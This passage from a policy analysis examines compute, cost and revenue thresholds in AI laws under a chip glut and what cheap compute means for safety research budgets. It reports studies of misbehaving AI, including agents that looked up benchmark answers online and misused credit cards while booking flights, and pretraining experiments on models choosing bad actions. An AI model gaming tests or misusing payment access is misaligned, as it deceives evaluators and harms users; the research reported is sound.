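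Epoch AI concludes that governments using compute thresholds will have to cope with many models or raise the thresholds over time. A law could raise its threshold automatically by covering only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. By mid-2025, only five of the 12 developers that had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP had reached that level. But companies usually keep secret how much compute they use, so a developer might not know whether the law applied to it. Raising the threshold would also exempt new models that were at least as capable as ones the law used to cover.

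### Thresholds in dollars

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, tried to spare small developers with a cost test. According to a 2024 California Assembly committee analysis, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train and, at least initially, used more than 10^26 operations.

At late-November rents, the cost test would make no difference, because any run above 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million. It would start to matter if the H100's rent fell below about $1.42 an hour. At $1.00, a developer could use 1.4 × 10^26 operations without being covered, and at $0.40 it could use 3.6 × 10^26. A model that the law would cover if trained during a boom could therefore be exempt if trained during a bust. Even at the October 2025 low of $1.70, a 10^26 run would have cost $119 million,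 so rents would have had to fall further before the cost test exempted any run above that size.

Which training runs a cost threshold covers also depends on how the law prices compute. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate had a similar $100 million test and valued compute at the average published price of American cloud services when training began. Cloud companies are slow to change their advertised prices, so a developer that paid $1.20 an hour in a glut might have to use a published average of $1.60. A run of 10^26 operations that cost $84 million would then count as $112 million and be covered. Developers were to assess the price themselves, within reason, which would have left room for argument about which prices to include.

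The draft reserved its duties for developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. A company that had spent that much during the boom would still have had those duties after prices fell, while a newcomer could have built an equally large model for $28 million without taking them on. This would help newcomers compete but would not make their models safer.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

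### Strong models below the line

Anthropic's figures from December 2026 are the best evidence so far for Newsom's concern. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Jared Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Those models include some that advanced the frontier, and many took far fewer operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

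These models stay below the threshold even when operations are counted as SB 53 requires. As backslashN points out, Anthropic has clarified that its figures already include reinforcement learning and other training after the first run. Nesov adds that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic would still be a large developer under both state laws. But both laws require reports only on a company's frontier models, and California only encourages developers to report incidents that involve smaller ones.

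Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish says that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributes many recent capability gains to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

Algorithmic progress quickly weakens compute thresholds. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in about 15 months. A developer could also deliberately stay below the threshold by stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations, which would set it back by only about three weeks of algorithmic progress.

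Developers could also avoid the threshold through distillation. New York's draft covered models distilled from a covered model, but the amended act mentions only the 10^26 operations. The state thresholds also don't count the compute used to run a finished model, although many surplus chips could let an agent attempt a task hundreds of times. The draft would have required large developers to explain how they tested whether a model became more dangerous when run with more compute. The amended act doesn't include that requirement in its list of what a safety framework must cover, and it would be worth restoring before a glut.

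A glut of cheap chips puts more small developers above a fixed compute threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt some of them, but it would also add to the number of capable models that already fall below it because of better algorithms.

### A lower threshold

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

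The investor David Sacks objects that a federal bill Anthropic drafted, which uses the 10^25 threshold, will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That seems exaggerated while a 10^25 run costs $22 million and the research behind it several times more, but it would be more plausible in a glut. The lower threshold would also give regulators only about 15 months before the capabilities that now take 10^26 operations could be reached with fewer than 10^25.

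### Revenue, capability and research compute

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update its definitions, starting by January 1, 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. No measure does well on all of these:

| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Likely effect of a bust |
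|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per model | Usually | Roughly, from chip and rental records | Covers more small developers |
| Cost of compute | Only once the price is known | Yes, with invoices or published prices | Covers fewer models |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Covers fewer companies |
| Measured capability | No | Yes, with access to the model | Depends on how many strong models developers train |
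| Total research compute | Roughly | Only with detailed audits | Covers more companies |

Revenue is the easiest to check, and it keeps expensive duties away from companies that can't afford them. But it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A bust could make that happen sooner while exempting more companies. If a developer's revenue fell from $600 million to $400 million, it would no longer have to maintain a safety framework the following year, even if it had just trained its strongest model on cheap chips.

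A decentralized project may have no revenue. New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the people behind a training run over the internet could together count as a developer, though still a small one.

Measured capability comes closest to what lawmakers care about, and McCandlish wants regulation to take it into account. The main objection is that nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then a thief may be able to steal it. Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, so a regulator that ran the test only once would probably have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

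Pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text, is a more uniform measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It leaves out everything a model learns through reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at coding. A law based on loss would also have to specify which text to test on, because some text is easier to predict.

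A threshold on a company's total research compute would count the experiments that a per-model threshold misses. At late-November rental prices, the $216 million that Z.ai spent on research compute in a year would buy about 10^26 operations. Only about an eighth of that spending went to final training runs, so a per-model threshold of 10^26 could miss a company that a yearly research threshold of 10^26 would catch. But a company that copies published algorithms or distills another company's model needs much less research, and could build something dangerous while staying below both thresholds.

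Research compute is also harder to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which each company logs every job, with its GPU-hours, chip type, model and purpose. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could exploit loopholes in a basic version, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough for a threshold, since companies' budgets differ by far more than 6%. The burden of keeping these records is a bigger problem, because a startup renting from several struggling neoclouds may not have the staff to do it, and the neoclouds may not survive long enough to confirm the records.

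### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that governments should use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what safeguards those models need. It also expects regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology and the market change.

This approach suits a glut better than attaching every duty to one compute threshold, provided the first step is cheap. A startup that spent $2.8 million training a model with 10^25 FLOP could notify a regulator and let a government institute test the model. Whatever its revenue, the startup would owe the expensive duties only if the tests found dangerous abilities. The institute would need enough staff to test dozens more models a year, and surplus chips would help only with the computing.

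Some dangerous models would still fall below the compute threshold. Regulators would need the power to bring these smaller models under the rules when outside tests or an incident gave them reason to, much as the European Commission already can. They would have to use this power on an open-weight model before its release.

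## Would cheap compute help academic and independent safety research?

Regulators who want to judge models by testing them need people outside the AI companies who can run the tests. Cheap compute would help academic and independent researchers most when they train many models or study the largest open-weight ones. It would help less with small studies that already cost little, and it would not give researchers access to models that their owners keep private.

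### What outside researchers have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for renting cloud chips, and 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't spread one job over several servers. The survey was small and is now old, but later figures also suggest a shortage. Australian universities had an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). The country's two national supercomputing centers reported record demand for time in 2026, according to the Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Record Demand Highlights Australia's Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*.

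American researchers can apply for computing time through shared programs such as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024 and has more than 25 private partners, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But the best-equipped institutions use national computing resources the most. Major research universities supplied about 71% of the users from 2014 to 2023.

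Compute may not be researchers' main concern. In *Resource Democratization*, an older survey of more than 500 AI researchers, respondents were more concerned about talent and data. The survey team told AIhub that academics without much compute had already chosen projects that didn't need it. If so, cheap chips wouldn't do much for their current projects, but could change which projects the next group of researchers chooses.

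### What safety studies cost

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model, so they need its parameters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which are networks added to imitate part of a model in a form that is easier to understand. Most of the work used a 4-billion-parameter Google model, and the whole project took roughly 900 to 1,000 H200-hours. At the H100's late-November rent, 1,000 hours would cost about $3,100, or $5,000 at SpaceX's asking price for H200s. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) needed about 600 A100-hours, which would cost less than $1,000 today.

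If rents fell to $0.40, the transcoder project would save about $2,700. That would pay for 18 hours of an experienced safety researcher's time at $150 an hour, the rate one recent project paid.

The savings are much larger for anyone studying a model close to the frontier. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs the memory of 35 H100s, which in practice means using five eight-chip servers. Renting them for a month costs about $89,000 now and would cost $12,000 at $0.40 per chip-hour. A university group could plausibly pay the lower price from an ordinary grant.

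Some researchers train models with deliberate flaws to learn where the flaws come from. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model behaves worse after reading about badly behaved AI. It compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model by asking each to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary version chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AI, which made up about 1% of the training text, raised this to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%.

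Each training run took about 20,000 H100-hours. The team relied on donated compute and couldn't afford to repeat the runs with different random starting points. The lack of repeats matters little for the fall to 9%, but the rise to 51% is small enough to be partly chance, and it disappeared on a second set of questions. At $1.00 an hour, the money that now pays for one set of four runs would pay for three sets, enough for a basic check.

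A better experimental design can save more money than a chip glut. Tice and colleagues also trained a model that saw documents about well-behaved AI only in the final billion tokens of training. After the usual fine-tuning, it chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw them throughout. At the same speed, training on the final billion tokens would take about 36 H100-hours and cost $110 for a team that already had a suitable base model.

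Cheap chips would also do little to make the models that researchers train themselves more realistic. The models in this study were too weak for tests that involve using tools or reasoning through long tasks. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, compute rises with the square of the model's size. At $0.40 an hour, the original budget would therefore train a model with about 19 billion parameters instead of 6.9 billion, which is still far smaller than Kimi K3.

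Evaluations of agents cost more because each test can involve many steps. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They found in the logs that agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online and misused credit cards while booking flights, which a final score would not have shown. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of that project's benchmarks at roughly $800 in usage fees. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass over one software benchmark can cost more than $2,200 with an expensive model, and proposes stopping runs once their outcome is predictable.

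The logs from the $40,000 project contain 2.5 billion tokens, so the project cost about $16 per million tokens. At the late-November average of $0.65 per million, the same number of tokens would cost about $1,600. Much of that difference comes from choosing cheaper models, which doesn't help someone who has to test an expensive one.

Universities ought to be good at replication, but a lack of compute can delay it. Researchers at first attributed most of the success of CLIP, an influential image model from OpenAI, to one part of its training method. Khandelwal and colleagues note that controlled experiments showed this was an exaggeration, but only three years later. They also estimate that eight H100s could retrain RoBERTa, a Meta language model from 2019, in 23 days. Neither example is safety research, but a safety claim based on one company's training run needs the same kind of check.

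| Project | H100 rent of $3.08 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study of a small model | $3,100 | $1,000 | $400 |
| Retraining RoBERTa | $13,600 | $4,400 | $1,800 |
| 21,730 agent runs, if fees followed rents | $40,000 | $13,000 | $5,200 |
| One month of access to Kimi K3's internals | $89,000 | $29,000 | $12,000 |
| Pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models | $246,000 | $80,000 | $32,000 |

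### What cheap chips would not supply

Outside testers of the strongest closed models depend on the companies' goodwill. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Several testers often have to share one connection to the model, with a usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". A company with idle chips could raise the usage limits at little cost, but it would still decide who gets access.

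Replicating a company's result takes its training data, code and records as well as chips. An outsider who gets a different result with an open-weight model may have found a mistake or unknowingly used a different training method. More chips would let the outsider try more variations, but only the company's records could show which explanation is right.

Some tests are expensive for reasons other than compute. The chief executive of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a harder version of a hacking benchmark would require secret software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A researcher could already rent at least 16,000 H100-hours for the price of one flaw.

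Researchers also need engineers who can keep a cluster working. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, gives safety researchers free access to a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs and has a team that supports its users, according to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*. As of September 2025, CAIS accepted new outside applicants only if they had safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization.

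AI agents may ease the shortage of skilled people for some work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents invent ways to reduce failures such as deception in small models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, and every method got roughly 30 minutes of training on one H200. The best agent method beat the best idea from experienced researchers on all seven failures that people had worked on. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was the highest of about 150.

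Training 150 methods takes about 75 GPU-hours, or $230 at current H100 rental prices, and fees for using the AI agents could reach $960. If open-weight models could do the agents' work, a glut would reduce both costs and let a small group run far more of these searches. But people would still have to build the benchmark that the approach needs to measure success.

### Donations and staff after a bust

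Money for safety research increasingly depends on the value of AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the company's November IPO price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. In February the company was valued at $380 billion (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). If its valuation fell back to that level, the pledge would be worth about $28 billion.

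That would still be far more than the projects described here would cost, so timing may be a bigger problem than the total. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and a crash before then would reduce what they could donate. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, since global health and animal welfare groups also hope for some of the money. Nonprofits that hire staff in the expectation of donations would be the most exposed.

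Cheap chips would make up for only a modest loss of donations. Suppose a safety nonprofit spends $1.5 million a year on staff and $500,000 on chips. If chip rents fell from $3.08 to $1.00, it would save about $340,000 a year. A 17% fall in donations would cancel that saving, and any larger fall would force it to cut staff or research.

Government grants depend less on AI share prices, but they are also getting harder to win. The NSF funded 19% of proposals in fiscal 2025, down from 26%, and the number of new grants fell by about a fifth, according to Allen and Taufer.

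There is much less evidence on staff. Safety groups might hire researchers laid off in a bust, but junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000, so even after a large fall in pay they could be too expensive for many universities. Some might accept much less to do work they care about. But an organization that has just lost its main donor can't hire them at any salary, so researchers and cheap chips could both become available when safety groups have the least money for them.

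### Ways to pass on surplus chips

Donated time is the simplest option, because researchers don't have to house the chips. Voltage Park, a neocloud, promised the NAIRR pilot one million H100-hours and direct support for researchers, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). The promised hours are enough for 50 of the 6.9-billion-parameter training runs, or about 1,100 hours for each of the pilot's 900 teams.

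A glut would make such gifts much cheaper. When a neocloud could rent out every chip at $3.08 an hour, giving away a million chip-hours costs it $3.1 million in lost income. If the chips would otherwise sit idle in space it has already paid for, the main extra cost is about $130,000 of electricity. But lenders may object to any gift from a company that is behind on its payments, and a donor could withdraw the offer when paying customers return. Researchers planning a three-year project would need a written commitment that stays in force if the company is sold.

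Discounted rental gives researchers more choice, but it doesn't help those with no cloud budget. Grant agencies could fix that by awarding credits that any approved provider would accept. Credits in GPU-hours would protect researchers if rents rose again, while credits in dollars would buy more compute if rents kept falling.

Some universities already use old hardware. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) reports that two German institutions let students work on decommissioned systems. Buying hardware has also been much cheaper than renting it. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues found that an eight-chip A100 server cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

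A deep glut could reverse that advantage. Even a free eight-chip H100 server costs about $34,000 a year to run. Renting eight H100s around the clock at $0.40 per chip-hour would cost $28,000, and the university could stop paying whenever it didn't need them. At $1.00, the same rental would cost $70,000, so the free server would be cheaper if researchers used it at least half the time. A department might still prefer the server at lower rents if the university paid for the electricity.

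Larger gifts need a permanent operating budget. At $0.65 per chip-hour, a managed cluster of 256 donated H100s would cost about $1.5 million a year to run. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) has received $35 million over five years to operate NAIRR, and it could help match donated time with researchers. But the award does not cover buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so someone else would have to pay for the chips.

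### Whether capability research would gain more

Cheap chips would also help people make AI more capable, and most research compute already goes to that. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Capability advances at this pace:

φ(F)(xK)^ε

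F is the current level of capability, φ(F) is how productive research is at that level, K is total compute, and x is the share spent on capability research. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace of capability research responds to compute. With ε = 1/2, as in Gan's main scenario, 3.08 times as much compute would speed up capability research by about 75%. Safety learning in the model depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. If compute for every use grew by the same proportion, safety researchers would have less time to learn before each new capability arrived.

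This is a serious objection to treating cheap compute as good for safety in itself. But the assumption about shares fits a large laboratory better than a university group that can't afford to repeat an experiment. That group would learn more from three times as many runs, however much compute others had. The leading companies might also cut their spending in a bust and gain little or no compute.

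A glut could also make it easier to increase the share of compute that goes to safety research. In Gan's scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. Those probabilities are assumptions and results of a scenario, not forecasts. Customers would lose service under this policy, but they would lose almost none if they had already left chips idle. The laboratory could just as easily use the idle chips for capability research, so safety research would benefit only if the laboratory's managers or a regulator chose to prioritize it.

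Donors can make that choice themselves by reserving time for safety projects, as CAIS does. Reviewers won't always be able to tell the two kinds of research apart, and good safety work sometimes improves capabilities too. But the donations are small enough to limit the harm from mistakes. Voltage Park's million hours would cost $3.1 million at late-November rents, about 0.03% of what Anthropic paid for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.
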